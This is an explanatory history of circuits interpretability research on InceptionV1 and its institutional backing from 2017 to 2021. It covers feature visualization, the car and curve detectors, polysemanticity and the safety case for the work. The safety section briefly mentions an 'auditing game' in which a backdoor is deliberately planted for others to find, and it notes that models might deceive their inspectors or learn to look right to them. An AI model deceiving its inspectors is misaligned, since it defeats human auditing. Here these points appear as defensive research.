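# How Google Brain, OpenAI and Anthropic sustained neural network circuits research, 2017 to 2021

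## What is circuits research, and what does it need?

Circuits research is the attempt to explain an artificial neural network by working out what its internal parts respond to and how those parts combine. A neural network learns its task from examples, so nobody writes the rules it ends up following. Engineers can train one to sort photographs into a thousand categories without knowing how it tells the categories apart. Circuits researchers try to work out a trained network's method from the numbers inside it.

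Between 2017 and 2021, one small group led by Chris Olah did most of this work. He led it first at Google Brain, Google's deep learning research team, then at OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic, which he and some colleagues left OpenAI to start. Mechanistic interpretability is the later, broader name for reverse-engineering the computations inside neural networks.

### Neurons, weights, features and circuits

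A neuron is one unit of a network. It takes in numbers and puts out a single number, its activation. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer draws its inputs from the one before. A weight is a learned number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. To find a neuron's activation, the network multiplies each input x by its weight w, adds up the products, adds a constant b (the bias), and replaces a negative result with zero:

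activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

So a positive weight means that the earlier neuron excites the later one, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it.

Most of the early work concerned a single network, InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google had released to the public. It was trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, and its top five guesses include the correct label 89.5% of the time, according to *Summit* (2019), a paper on a tool for visualizing such networks. Its nine main layers are named mixed3a through mixed5b. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from a 2024 episode, Olah says the network has about 10,000 neurons.

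That number is small because InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which reuses each neuron across the whole image. Arthur Frost, in a script for the video channel Rational Animations, describes this as sliding a little grid of weights across the picture. A grid with positive weights at the top and negative weights at the bottom gives a high number wherever the picture is brighter above than below, so it detects one kind of edge. The network needs only one such neuron for the whole picture, so a few people can look at every neuron.

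A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve or a wheel, that a neuron or combination of neurons represents. A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them that together carry out a recognisable computation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which introduced these terms to most readers, defines a feature more exactly as a direction, meaning a weighted mix of the neurons in one layer. The simplest case is a single neuron. When two features in adjacent layers are single neurons, the link between them is the weight connecting those neurons. When they are mixes n₁ and n₂, and W is the table of all weights between the two layers, the link is n₁Wn₂ᵀ. This is the sum of the weights between the neurons in one mix and those in the other, with each weight multiplied by both neurons' shares in their mixes.

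Olah likes to compare neurons to the variables in a computer program and weights to its code. The comparison explains why researchers need to understand neurons before they can interpret the weights between them. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, he points out that researchers had long looked at the weights in a network's first layer, because those weights attach to the red, green and blue of the image and anyone can see what they mean. Deeper in the network, a weight connects two neurons, and it is useless until someone finds out what both of them detect.

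One way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run many images through the network and collect those that activate it most. This can mislead, because if every image shows a dog, the neuron may be responding to dogs, to fur, or to something else that appears with dogs. Feature visualization avoids this problem by creating a new image. The researcher starts with random pixels and changes them step by step to increase the neuron's activation. This alone produces something like television static, so the researcher also shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly at each step, which breaks up the static and leaves real shapes. Everything in the finished image is there because it raised the activation. In Frost's example, a neuron that seemed to respond to dogs turned out to respond to snouts.

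### The car detector

Neuron 447 in the layer mixed4c responds to cars. Its strongest inputs from the previous layer are a window detector, a wheel detector and a car body detector. The position of each part matters too, because the link between two neurons in a convolutional network is a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3 or 5 by 5, with one weight for each relative position. The researchers could see from the grids that windows count towards a car at the top and wheels at the bottom. The body belongs in the middle, though Olah says it counts almost everywhere, and most in the lower part.

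A made-up example shows how positive and negative weights let the neuron detect an upright car. A window has a weight of +2 at the top and −1 at the bottom. A wheel has a weight of +2 at the bottom and −1 at the top. A car body has a weight of +1, and the bias is −3. An upright car then scores 2 + 2 + 1 − 3 = 2, and the neuron fires. The same car upside down scores −1 − 1 + 1 − 3 = −4, which the network sets to zero. A lone window in the wall of a house scores 2 − 3 = −1, so the neuron does not fire.

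Olah calls the real version a "very simple, crude recipe". It is valuable because it is a claim that can turn out false. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. For curve detectors, the group even set all the weights by hand and got similar behaviour. Even there, Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose role they do not understand. The same caution applies to explaining a car detector by its three strongest inputs.

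The pieces are also tiny compared with whole models. Olah estimated that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood by 2021 contained about 50,000 parameters (the numbers a network learns). The biggest language models had hundreds of billions. He said this gap scared him more than anything else about the approach.

### Neurons with several meanings

The car detector is a good teaching example because each part of it stands for one thing. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. For example, neuron 55 in the layer mixed4e responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization shows whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets as separate items, which suggests that the neuron is not detecting some subtle likeness between cats and cars.

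Neurons with several meanings obstruct the central step of circuits research, which is interpreting weights. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, a single weight represents 25 possible connections, and researchers can't examine them separately. A strong weight from a cat-and-car neuron to a later neuron might be part of recognizing cats, cars, or both.

What happens to the car feature suggests why these neurons exist. Layer mixed4c has a clean car detector, but the next layer spreads the feature over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition and believe it saves space, because the network can store a feature without dedicating a neuron to it. A later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear together. A layer can store many features this way because, although n neurons allow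 only n directions at right angles to one another, the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

According to Olah, even neurons that seem to detect a single feature do so imperfectly. He says that when a curve detector is active at 5% of its maximum, the image usually does not contain the curve it is supposed to detect. That weak activity could be noise or part of another feature.

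The problem was worst in the deeper layers, where the number of polysemantic neurons limited the early circuit analysis, according to *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025). Later researchers partly overcame it with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a layer's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of them active at once. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that this method recovered the known curve detectors and found others, at orientations for which no single neuron existed. The first researchers, who studied the network neuron by neuron, had therefore missed features even among the curve detectors, which were probably its best-studied features. They had no such tool between 2017 and 2021, and had to work around the polysemantic neurons or reason through them case by case.

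### A different aim from saliency maps

Few people who studied neural networks in those years worked this way. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that mattered to one output, were much more common. If a network labels a photograph as a car, for example, a saliency map might highlight the wheels. This can help someone check a single decision, but it doesn't show how the network combines wheels with windows, or what it would do with a wheel at the top of the next picture. Researchers can work out both from the circuit, for every picture.

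Circuits researchers hoped eventually to explain whole networks in this way, building up from pieces small enough to check. They accepted that the pieces would cover very little of a network for a long time. Most other interpretability researchers wanted more immediate results, and they measured them with benchmark scores, borrowed from machine learning, or user studies, borrowed from human-computer interaction, in which people report whether an explanation helped. Olah thought a user study might well suit saliency maps, since it is very hard to say rigorously which pixels "mattered" to such a complicated function. For circuits he preferred the standard of natural science, which is whether a statement about the network is true, although this gave researchers no score to show their employers each year.

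### What the work costs and what it merely requires

A group doing circuits research needs salaries, a trained model, computing power, people who can build interactive visualizations, somewhere to publish, and years in which nobody demands benchmark gains, though only some of these are expensive.

Circuits research takes a lot of work by well-paid specialists, so salaries are a major cost for any funder. *Zoom In* refers to "thousands of hours" spent studying individual neurons, and a full-time working year is about 2,000 hours. The group also needed software to navigate a network with so many parts, and *Zoom In* credits four of its six authors with building it.

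At first, circuits researchers could use a free trained model, InceptionV1. It was the same for everyone, so a researcher in one place could refer to neuron 447 and a researcher elsewhere could look it up. Olah said in 2021 that interpretability suits people with small budgets, because someone has to train a model only once and many others can then study it. Circuits researchers therefore needed little computing power compared with a group training its own large models.

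Model access and computing power, which were minor needs for tracing circuits in InceptionV1, became major ones for doing the same in a leading language model. Large models cost a great deal to run as well as to train, ordinary research software fails on them, and the engineers who know how to handle them mostly work where the models are trained. Olah estimated that safety researchers who relied on other people's large models would work one to three years behind the newest ones. That figure was a personal guess, given while he was explaining the case for Anthropic, his new company, but it is hard to dispute that such researchers would lag behind.

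The remaining needs are more unusual than expensive. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, the second of two interviews from 2021, Olah attributes his early advantage to combining machine learning with drawing. He says he was exceptional at neither but may for a while have been the best in the world at the two together. Drawing mattered because averages and line plots can hide nearly everything of interest in a network. The researchers had to find ways to show thousands of neurons and weights at once, and then needed a journal that would publish the results. They mostly used Distill, an online journal with interactive figures, which Olah had helped to found.

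Patience was perhaps the scarcest thing circuits research needed. By 2021 Olah had worked on interpretability on and off for about seven years, and had dropped at least two earlier approaches that did not scale or did not work well. A colleague he respected had told him that all interpretability research was "bullshit". His findings had generally not made models more capable, which he liked because he cared about safety and did not want to speed up the field. An employer with products to improve might have been less pleased. He called the idea that people could really understand neural networks a big bet that most others were not making.

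Lab patronage is a company's support for research through salaries, computing power, access to models and freedom to choose problems. Google Brain, OpenAI and Anthropic gave this group that support in turn.

| Employer | Dates | Olah's position | Work from the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain | 2017 to 2018, at the end of Olah's four years there | Researcher | Feature visualization |
| OpenAI | 2018 to December 2020 | Founder and leader of the Clarity team, which worked on interpretability | *Zoom In* and the Circuits thread, a series of linked articles in Distill |
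| Anthropic | From 2021 | Co-founder, in a company of 17 people by the time of his first 2021 interview | First circuits in language models |

This table shows that the work happened in companies, but not that it could have happened only there. *Zoom In* lists OpenAI as the affiliation of all six of its authors. Whether the work needed a company also depends on what universities, foundations and private donors could have supported, and the answer may differ from year to year. In principle, anyone with a salary, a copy of InceptionV1 and a great deal of patience could have traced the car detector. But Olah says the group's later study of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, would have been impossible without access to state-of-the-art models and close work with the people building them.

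## Why did Google Brain pay for this work, and why did it leave?

Olah came to Google Brain without a degree, having left the University of Toronto after his first year. He then held a Thiel Fellowship, a two-year grant for people under 20, and used it to design 3D printers before switching to machine learning after about a year. He learned much of it from Michael Nielsen, who was writing a textbook on neural networks in Toronto and ran a seminar to practise for it. Olah told 80,000 Hours that Nielsen treated him much like a graduate student for six months or a year. Olah then wrote to research groups asking to visit, passed up a PhD place, and gave talks on results he calls "very modestly interesting". After a talk at Google, Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Google Brain, offered him an internship, which lasted two years.

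Google Brain had about 30 people at the time, and even the other interns were PhD students, quite a bit older than Olah. He did some work on models that generate data and played a very minor part in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software. Mostly he tried to find out what went on inside neural networks, a question very few people were studying, and many of his early attempts did not work well. He also spent much of his time writing blog posts that explained machine learning with diagrams.

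Olah most likely stayed at Google Brain for between four and five years, though accounts range from four to six. The 80,000 Hours interviewer said four, while Olah said "five-ish" and perhaps six. A speaker biography on MIT CSAIL's *HCI Seminar* page gives five and dates his move to OpenAI to the following October. That must be October 2018, because Google's blog lists him as an intern in June 2015, as a research scientist by March 2017, and as still at Google Brain in March 2018. If he stayed five years, he arrived in late 2013, which leaves little time beforehand for the year he spent on 3D printers and his months with Nielsen.

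### DeepDream

The first result to attract wide attention came from Google's Zurich office, where Alexander Mordvintsev was an engineer on a team that kept spam and pornography out of search results. He wanted to know what happened in the hidden layers of image classifiers, between the input and the final answer. This was not part of his job, but Google allowed engineers to spend up to a fifth of their time on other company-related projects. The historian of science Arthur I. Miller, in *DeepDream*, dates the breakthrough to the early hours of 18 May 2015, when Mordvintsev woke up, wrote the code at home and posted some pictures on an internal website. One showed a cat with extra eyes on its head and haunches. It was still afternoon at headquarters in California, and the pictures spread quickly.

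DeepDream keeps the network's weights fixed and changes a photograph to increase the sum of the squared activations in a chosen layer. The slope of a² is 2a, so a neuron that is already active affects the changes more than one that is barely active. If part of a cloud slightly activates a bird detector, the program makes that part more like a bird. This activates the detector more strongly, so it has more effect on the next step. Dogs appeared in many of the pictures because the training images included 118 dog breeds.

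The idea of fixing the weights and changing the image came before Mordvintsev's work, although Miller credits him with it. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) traces the idea to a 2009 paper by Dumitru Erhan and colleagues. It credits the 2015 work with shifting the image slightly between steps and working at several scales.

Olah heard Mordvintsev give a talk about the results and dropped all his other projects. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) described the method publicly a month after the discovery. The three had also used the method to find out what the network associated with single classes. The images for "dumbbell" all included a muscular arm, perhaps because the network had never been shown a dumbbell without one. Engineers could therefore use the method to check whether a network had learned the right thing. The post also suggested that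 the method might help improve network designs and that artists might like it, which they did after Google released the code that July.

Olah later felt "a little sad" about DeepDream, because it drew attention before its makers understood what they had found. He compares it to a stage in the invention of the microscope, when somebody noticed that a distorted piece of glass enlarged parts of what lay behind it. Psychologists wrote to him about the likeness to psychedelic visions, but he never followed it up. He says the attention did little to advance the research. A DeepDream picture mixes the starting photograph with everything a layer detects, so nobody can tell from it which neuron produced which eye.

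### Making a picture of one neuron

*Feature Visualization*, published in Distill in November 2017, turned generated images into a tool for studying neural networks, with a narrower target. The method could maximize one neuron at one position in the image, or the same neuron at every position at once, as in most of the article's pictures. It could also maximize an output class. For classes, maximizing the network's raw score produced better pictures than maximizing its final probability, perhaps because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to suppress the rival classes.

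Starting from random noise, the program calculates at each step how a small change in every pixel would affect the activation a, and moves the image x a little way in the direction that raises it:

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

Here η is the step size. Training a network uses the same calculus but changes the weights instead of the images.

In this plain form the method produces mostly static, even with a carefully chosen step size. The patterns in it seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not fully understand why the patterns form, but part of the cause is that some layers move their grid of weights several pixels at a time, or keep only the largest value in each small patch. Some pixels therefore affect the result more than their neighbours do, and the calculated changes form a checkerboard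 that builds up in the image with each step.

Researchers had already tried many ways of restricting the image, known as regularization. One is to penalize fine detail, for example by blurring the image at every step, but this also weakens real edges. Another is to train a second network on photographs and use it to keep the image realistic. This gives the most lifelike pictures, but a snout in the picture may have come from the second network and not from the neuron. The group therefore did not use a second network.

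It relied instead on random transformations. Before each step, the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. A checkerboard that excites a neuron only when it lines up exactly with the network's grids no longer does so once it moves, but a snout still excites the neuron after moving a few pixels.

The group's own list of contributions names another remedy, preconditioning, as probably the biggest technical advance in the article. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, and a program that adjusts every pixel separately ignores this. The group described the image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and scaled the waves so that all of them had equal energy. It also adjusted for the way red, green and blue tend to vary together. If z lists the strengths of the waves and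 M is the table that converts them into pixels, then x = Mz, and an uphill step in z changes the image by

Δx = η · MMᵀ · ∂a/∂x

Suppose M shrinks each wave in proportion to how fine it is, so a wave ten times finer is a tenth of the size in M. M appears twice in the formula, so that wave moves only a hundredth as far for the same slope. Broad shapes therefore form long before fine noise can. The change leaves every peak of the activation where it was, but it can alter which peak the program climbs. The researchers could not tell whether it led to better peaks or got to the same ones faster. Either way, the pictures looked much better after 2,560 steps each.

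Even a clear picture can mislead, because it shows only one thing that excites the neuron. One neuron in the layer mixed4a seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then made several pictures at once, using a method that favoured differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and one had edges curving the other way, which suggested that the neuron mostly responded to fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. However, favouring differences can add eyes that have nothing to do with the neuron.

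The work also depended on Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert. Mordvintsev wrote the code that all the experiments were based on, and had discovered that evening out coarse and fine detail in the calculated changes transformed the pictures. Olah recognized that this was equivalent to gradient ascent in different coordinates, and they developed the idea together. Schubert made the appendix, which has pictures for every neuron in InceptionV1 (the article uses the network's other name, GoogLeNet), so later researchers could look up a neuron without making the picture themselves.

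The article also reported that random mixtures of neurons often produced meaningful pictures, though less often than single neurons did. This result would become a problem for circuits research. The authors wrote that they had "almost no clue" how to choose meaningful mixtures.

### From neurons to decisions

Feature visualization shows what excites a neuron, but not what the network does with the neuron's output. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues published in March 2018 while Olah was still at Google, combined feature visualization with methods for studying how the network uses that output.

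Its simplest device was the "semantic dictionary". For a given photograph, the program listed the most active neurons at each position and showed the picture for each, so a reader saw a floppy ear and a snout instead of index numbers. The researchers preferred pictures to words because words lose detail. For example, InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in the droopiness and length of the ears they detect.

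They then estimated how much each neuron contributed to the answer. They multiplied its activation by the rate at which the answer changes with it:

contribution = aᵢ × ∂y/∂aᵢ

If a floppy-ear neuron has an activation of 3, and each extra unit raises the score for "Labrador retriever" by 0.5, the neuron contributes 1.5 to that score. This method assigns credit to things the network has detected, rather than to pixels as a saliency map does. The researchers could also apply it between two hidden layers to see which earlier detectors had contributed to the floppy-ear neuron's activation.

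This produced far too much information, since a single layer has tens of thousands of activations when each position is counted separately. The researchers reduced them with matrix factorization, a standard technique that approximates a large table as a product of smaller ones. It sorted activations that tended to occur together into a few groups, but each photograph needed its own groups.

The authors admitted that their estimates of contribution might be unreliable, because the network's answer can depend on several neurons in combination, and then there may be no correct way to divide the credit. They made an exception for adjacent layers, where the relationship is essentially linear. In 2018 the group was still mostly explaining one decision at a time. Later circuits research concentrated on the links between adjacent layers and read them from the weights, which stay the same for every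 photograph.

### What Google got for its money

Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), a blog post about the article, also announced the release of Lucid, the software library used to make the pictures. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had written most of it, starting from the DeepDream code. Its notebooks ran in a web browser, so readers could reproduce a picture by clicking a button, without installing anything. InceptionV1 was already public, so people outside Google now had both the network and the software for studying it.

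Olah mentions no business case for the work, and it probably did not need much of one. The identifiable costs were an internship, a few salaries, part of a Zurich engineer's working time, and computing on a network that Google had already trained. In return, Google got much publicity from DeepDream. The experiments ran on TensorFlow, which Google wanted other people to use, and Lucid was a free demonstration of what TensorFlow could do. Other researchers at Google also used the group's code.

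Google also tolerated projects it did not control. Carter and Olah both worked at Google Brain when they announced the journal *Distill* on Google's research blog, but they described it as an independent organization (Carter and Olah, 2017). Its partners included OpenAI and DeepMind.

This looks more like support for particular people than for a research program. Dean hired a young man with an unusual interest and let him pursue it. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* thanks Dean and Greg Corrado, another of Google Brain's founders, for the "supportive environment" there. Such support is generous, but it does not by itself provide for a team with its own staff and a multi-year plan.

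### The interpretability work that stayed

Google continued interpretability research after Olah left, and its best-known method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), suited a large company better than circuits research did. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, which measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, matters to a network's answer, such as "zebra".

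The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and runs both through the network. A simple classifier then learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The direction in which it separates them, v, stands for stripes. For each zebra photograph, the program calculates whether moving the activations slightly in that direction would raise the zebra score h:

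sensitivity = ∇h · v

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which this number is positive. If stripes raise the network's zebra score in 90 of 100 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. Any set of pictures will produce a direction, even if it is meaningless. The researchers therefore repeated the process, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discarded concepts whose scores did not differ reliably from 0.5.

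*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* notes that its mathematics is close to TCAV's. Both methods measure how a network's answer changes when its activations change. A TCAV user must first choose a concept to test, such as stripes, while Olah's group began with a neuron and tried to find out what it detected, which might be something nobody would have thought to test. Neither method recovers the steps of the computation, but starting from the neuron leads towards the study of circuits.

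TCAV had obvious uses. Kim and colleagues found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" in two widely used networks. With only 30 pictures per concept, they also confirmed the DeepDream finding about arms and dumbbells. They also tested a model that graded diabetic eye disease and often rated mild cases as moderate. TCAV showed that a type of aneurysm counted towards the model's mild grade, although doctors associate it with more serious disease. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysm less weight for that grade.

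The researchers also tested TCAV on networks for which they could estimate the right answer. They printed captions on the training images, sometimes with the wrong word, and then removed the captions to see which networks had relied on them. TCAV scores closely matched the results. When 50 people tried to judge the same thing from saliency maps, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

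In May 2019, after Olah had left, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2019), presented TCAV in *At I/O '19* as part of the company's work on bias. His example was a model that had learned to treat being male as a sign of being a doctor. One announcement at an event for software developers is not enough to show how Google divided its research budget. Still, TCAV gave a company something it could explain in two sentences and offer to customers, while tracing the connections in a car detector offered nothing comparable in 2018. TCAV also needed little expertise and worked on existing models without retraining.

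### Olah's account of leaving

Olah says that after a few years at Google he had a much stronger and "very idiosyncratic" idea of how to study neural networks, and he wanted to build a research group around it. He also wanted to practise open-notebook science, in which researchers publish their work as they do it. He saw no downside to being very public about interpretability and hoped that outsiders would join in.

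He discussed this at length with his manager and with Dean. He told 80,000 Hours that both were "incredibly supportive", and that all three agreed Google was probably not the best place for it. He then went to OpenAI and founded the Clarity team.

Olah does not explain what made Google the wrong place. A large company might hesitate to let staff publish unfinished work every week, or to give a whole team to a researcher whose approach few others shared, but these are guesses. He was speaking in 2021, about three years later, as the co-founder of another AI company, and had good reason to be polite about a former employer. Dean and the manager, whom Olah does not name, might describe it differently, for instance by saying that they turned down a request, where Olah remembers a shared conclusion.

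The verifiable facts are consistent with a friendly departure. Olah had thanked Dean in print about seven months before he moved, and researchers at Google and OpenAI published *Activation Atlas* together in March 2019. OpenAI may also have attracted him for reasons largely unrelated to Google. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* thanks several people for conversations about how interpretability relates to safety, including Dario Amodei, an old friend of Olah's who was by then working at OpenAI.

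Leaving Google Brain disrupted the research less than it might have, because Olah could continue with the same network, software and journal. Schubert also joined the Clarity team, but Mordvintsev, who had started DeepDream and written much of the early code, did not.

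## What did the OpenAI Clarity team do, and what did OpenAI supply?

In 2018, Olah founded his own team, Clarity, at OpenAI, which had started in San Francisco in 2015 as a donor-funded nonprofit. The team worked on what its members called the circuits agenda, which Olah described to 80,000 Hours as an attempt to understand neural networks fully. Google Brain had mostly backed individuals with unusual interests, whereas OpenAI paid several people to pursue the same one.

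Olah's slides for a 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, list the team's other members as Ludwig Schubert, Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov. According to Olah and colleagues, Olah began trying to explain neurons by their weights in 2018 and wrote several tools for it. Goh then worked out how several more neurons functioned and found the first motif, the group's word for a pattern that turns up in many circuits. In this motif, negative weights narrow what a neuron responds to. Cammarata then traced much larger and deeper circuits and brought in ideas from systems biology, which studies how genes and proteins regulate one another in networks.

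Schubert, Petrov, Cammarata and Shan Carter, Olah's partner on Distill, built the software. *Zoom In* lists Carter's affiliation as OpenAI, but Olah's slides from later that year list Carter among the team's friends at other organizations.

### Activation Atlas, a project with two employers

Carter was still at Google when he wrote *Activation Atlas* with Zan Armstrong, also at Google, and Schubert, Ian Johnson and Olah, who were at OpenAI. Distill published it in March 2019. They studied InceptionV1, which both companies could use freely, so neither had to share a private model.

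The authors wanted to see what neurons represent in combination, since feature visualization usually shows them one at a time. At any one position in a photograph, the neurons in a layer produce a list of several hundred activations. The researchers ran a million photographs through the network and kept the list from one random position in each. A standard algorithm then placed the million lists as points on a flat map, with similar lists close together. The researchers laid a grid over the map and averaged the lists in each cell:

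average for a cell = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

Here each h is one list of activations and n is the number of lists in the cell. Finally, they used feature visualization to make a picture for each average. On the finished map, pictures of animal heads might shade into pictures of fur and then grass.

An atlas can expose mistakes that nobody thought to test for. One atlas showed which combinations of activations counted towards "great white shark" and which towards "grey whale". The shark side included something like the stitching of a baseball, perhaps because it resembles a shark's mouth. Pasting a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale made the network classify it as a great white shark.

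However, averaging hides rare combinations, and a map of activations can't show how the network computes them. To find that out, the team had to study the weights.

### The case for the work as safety research

In November 2019 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger published *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, the fullest early account of why this work might matter for safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most tasks. Hubinger stressed that the post was his own interpretation. In a comment, Olah called it pretty accurate but credited much of the thinking to his team and a wider circle around Distill. He added that not everyone in that circle shared his views on safety.

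The first of the four reasons Olah gave Hubinger was auditing. Before releasing a model, its makers could inspect what it had learned, and if they found something dangerous, they could discard it and train another. The team practised with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly altered a network, for example so that it labelled any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another then had to find the change by examining the network's insides, without looking at its errors. The team hoped that methods that worked against a deliberate opponent would also catch accidental faults. Hubinger noted that auditing might fail if a model actively tried to deceive its inspectors.

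Machine learning researchers mostly improve models by trying many changes and keeping the ones that raise a benchmark score. Olah also hoped they would design models deliberately, by working out why a model behaves as it does and using that understanding to build the next one. He compared the current state of the field to building bridges by piling up wood. People who have only seen bridges built that way may not realize what could go wrong with a bigger one, but once they have seen an engineer calculate the loads, they notice when nobody has done the calculation.

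He also thought people could give a model feedback on how it reached an answer, as a teacher asks pupils to show their work. Olah and his co-authors had already warned in 2018 that the model might learn to look right to the people inspecting it. One of the team's projects, model diffing, might help with this problem. It aimed to compare two networks and describe their differences in terms of features, so that researchers could follow how a model changed during training.

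The last and most speculative reason was "microscope AI", a term that Cammarata coined. People would train a system to make predictions, look inside it to see what it had learned, and act on that knowledge themselves, rather than build a system that acts in the world. Olah doubted that this approach could compete with systems that act on their own, and mostly bet on the other three reasons. Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, wrote that people had changed how they play Go by learning from the moves of strong Go programs, but he knew of nobody who had learned anything new about the game by looking inside one.

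A more serious objection was that understanding models would help people build more powerful ones, perhaps before anyone knew how to make them safe. Hubinger and Olah both accepted that it probably would. Olah argued that if designing models through understanding works better than trial and error, AI will advance faster, but the whole field will also move to a safer way of working. If it doesn't, he thought, interpretability will do little to speed up AI and will still be useful for auditing.

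Olah thought trial and error was still far ahead of using knowledge of a model's insides to improve it. His team had found that InceptionV1's detectors for three-dimensional curvature all form in one place, which suggested adding neurons there to improve how the model handles shape. Meanwhile, he said, someone else had added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results.

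Olah had also asked researchers at leading labs what would make them care about interpretability. Almost all wanted it to give them steps for improving their models. This was awkward for a company team, because the results most likely to win over colleagues were also the most likely to speed up AI development. OpenAI evidently didn't insist that the team produce such results. Olah's best example of interpretability improving models was a paper on removing checkerboard patterns from generated images, and he pointed out that even there the main benefit wasn't a better score on a standard benchmark.

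### Three claims about neural networks

*Zoom In*, published in March 2020, made three claims that the group hoped others would build a field on. It followed the example of the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two of them survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues chose to state their own claims strongly even though some might also prove wrong.

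Their first claim was that features are the basic units of neural networks and that people can understand these features. Some researchers took it almost for granted that neurons detect meaningful things, while others thought that networks relied mainly on texture, or that people had misread the neurons they claimed to understand.

High-low frequency detectors were the group's best answer to the objection that people find wheels and ears in a network because they expect to. These neurons respond when one side of a patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth. Olah later told 80,000 Hours that he had never heard anyone predict them, and they puzzled the researchers at first. But they make sense in photographs, where a sharp object often stands in front of a blurred background. They seem to be one of several ways the network finds an object's edge.

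The next claim was that weights join features into circuits, which people can also understand. Besides the car detector, *Zoom In* describes a circuit for dog heads that spans four layers. The network detects heads facing left and heads facing right along separate, mirrored pathways, and each pathway inhibits the other. It then combines the two into neurons that respond to a head facing either way. In a much simplified version, L and R are the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head:

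left = max(0, L − R)

right = max(0, R − L)

head = left + right

If L is 3 and R is 1, then left is 2, right is 0 and head is 2. If L and R are both 3, the two cancel and head is 0. So a jumble of eyes, fur and snouts that fits both directions equally doesn't count as a head. (The real circuit also has more direct connections that bypass the two pathways.) The researchers were surprised that training had produced this arrangement, since detecting the jumble would have been much easier.

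They also tested the account by editing the network. When they removed a neuron that detects a head and neck facing right, the network misclassified animals facing right, according to Olah's slides.

The boldest claim was universality, the idea that similar features and circuits form in different networks. If so, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it to study each new model. Otherwise, they would have to start again with every model, and might do better to concentrate on a few that mattered most to society.

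The group acknowledged that its evidence that different networks learn similar features was only "anecdotal". It had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image classifiers, AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. It had also seen a couple of such simple features in models trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. Earlier researchers had shown that neurons in different networks often activate on the same images, but that doesn't prove that the neurons detect the same thing, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would also usually be active together.

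To show that circuits recur, researchers would have to identify the same features across several layers of several models and then find the same weights between them. *Zoom In* doesn't do this. Olah spoke more confidently in 2021, when he told 80,000 Hours that different networks learn "literally" the same weights between the same features, though he said later layers differ more. For example, a network trained on places has neurons for the angle from which a building is seen, but lacks the many dog detectors of an ImageNet model.

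### Do the curve detectors detect curves?

The group tried to settle the argument about features by studying one case thoroughly. Curve detectors were a good choice because they lay between edge detectors, which nearly everyone accepted, and detectors for things like ears and cars, which many people doubted. According to *Curve Detectors*, an article in the Circuits thread, the argument mattered because people might be able to reverse-engineer a whole network if every neuron and connection had a meaning they could find.

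The neurons are in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. They respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that curves are what these neurons detect, of which four concern the neurons' behaviour:

- Feature visualization reliably produces curves.
- The ImageNet photographs that activate a detector strongly contain curves at the expected angle. Those that activate it moderately tend to contain imperfect curves, or curves at a slightly different angle.
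- The detectors respond as expected to artificial curves, which the researchers drew at many angles and degrees of curvature and on different backgrounds. They don't respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
- When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one detector, its activation gradually fell and that of the next detector rose, and so on around the full circle.

Each test makes up for a weakness in another. A neuron that responds to photographs of curves may be responding to something else that usually accompanies curves, which a drawn curve on a plain background leaves out. A feature visualization shows only what can activate a neuron, so ordinary photographs are needed to show what usually does. Most of these tests came from neuroscientists, who have long used them to study animals' visual systems. Neuroscientists also criticized the group's methods directly.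 In 2019, one of them, Brian Wandell, pressed the group about tuning curves, which are graphs of how a neuron's response varies with a property such as angle.

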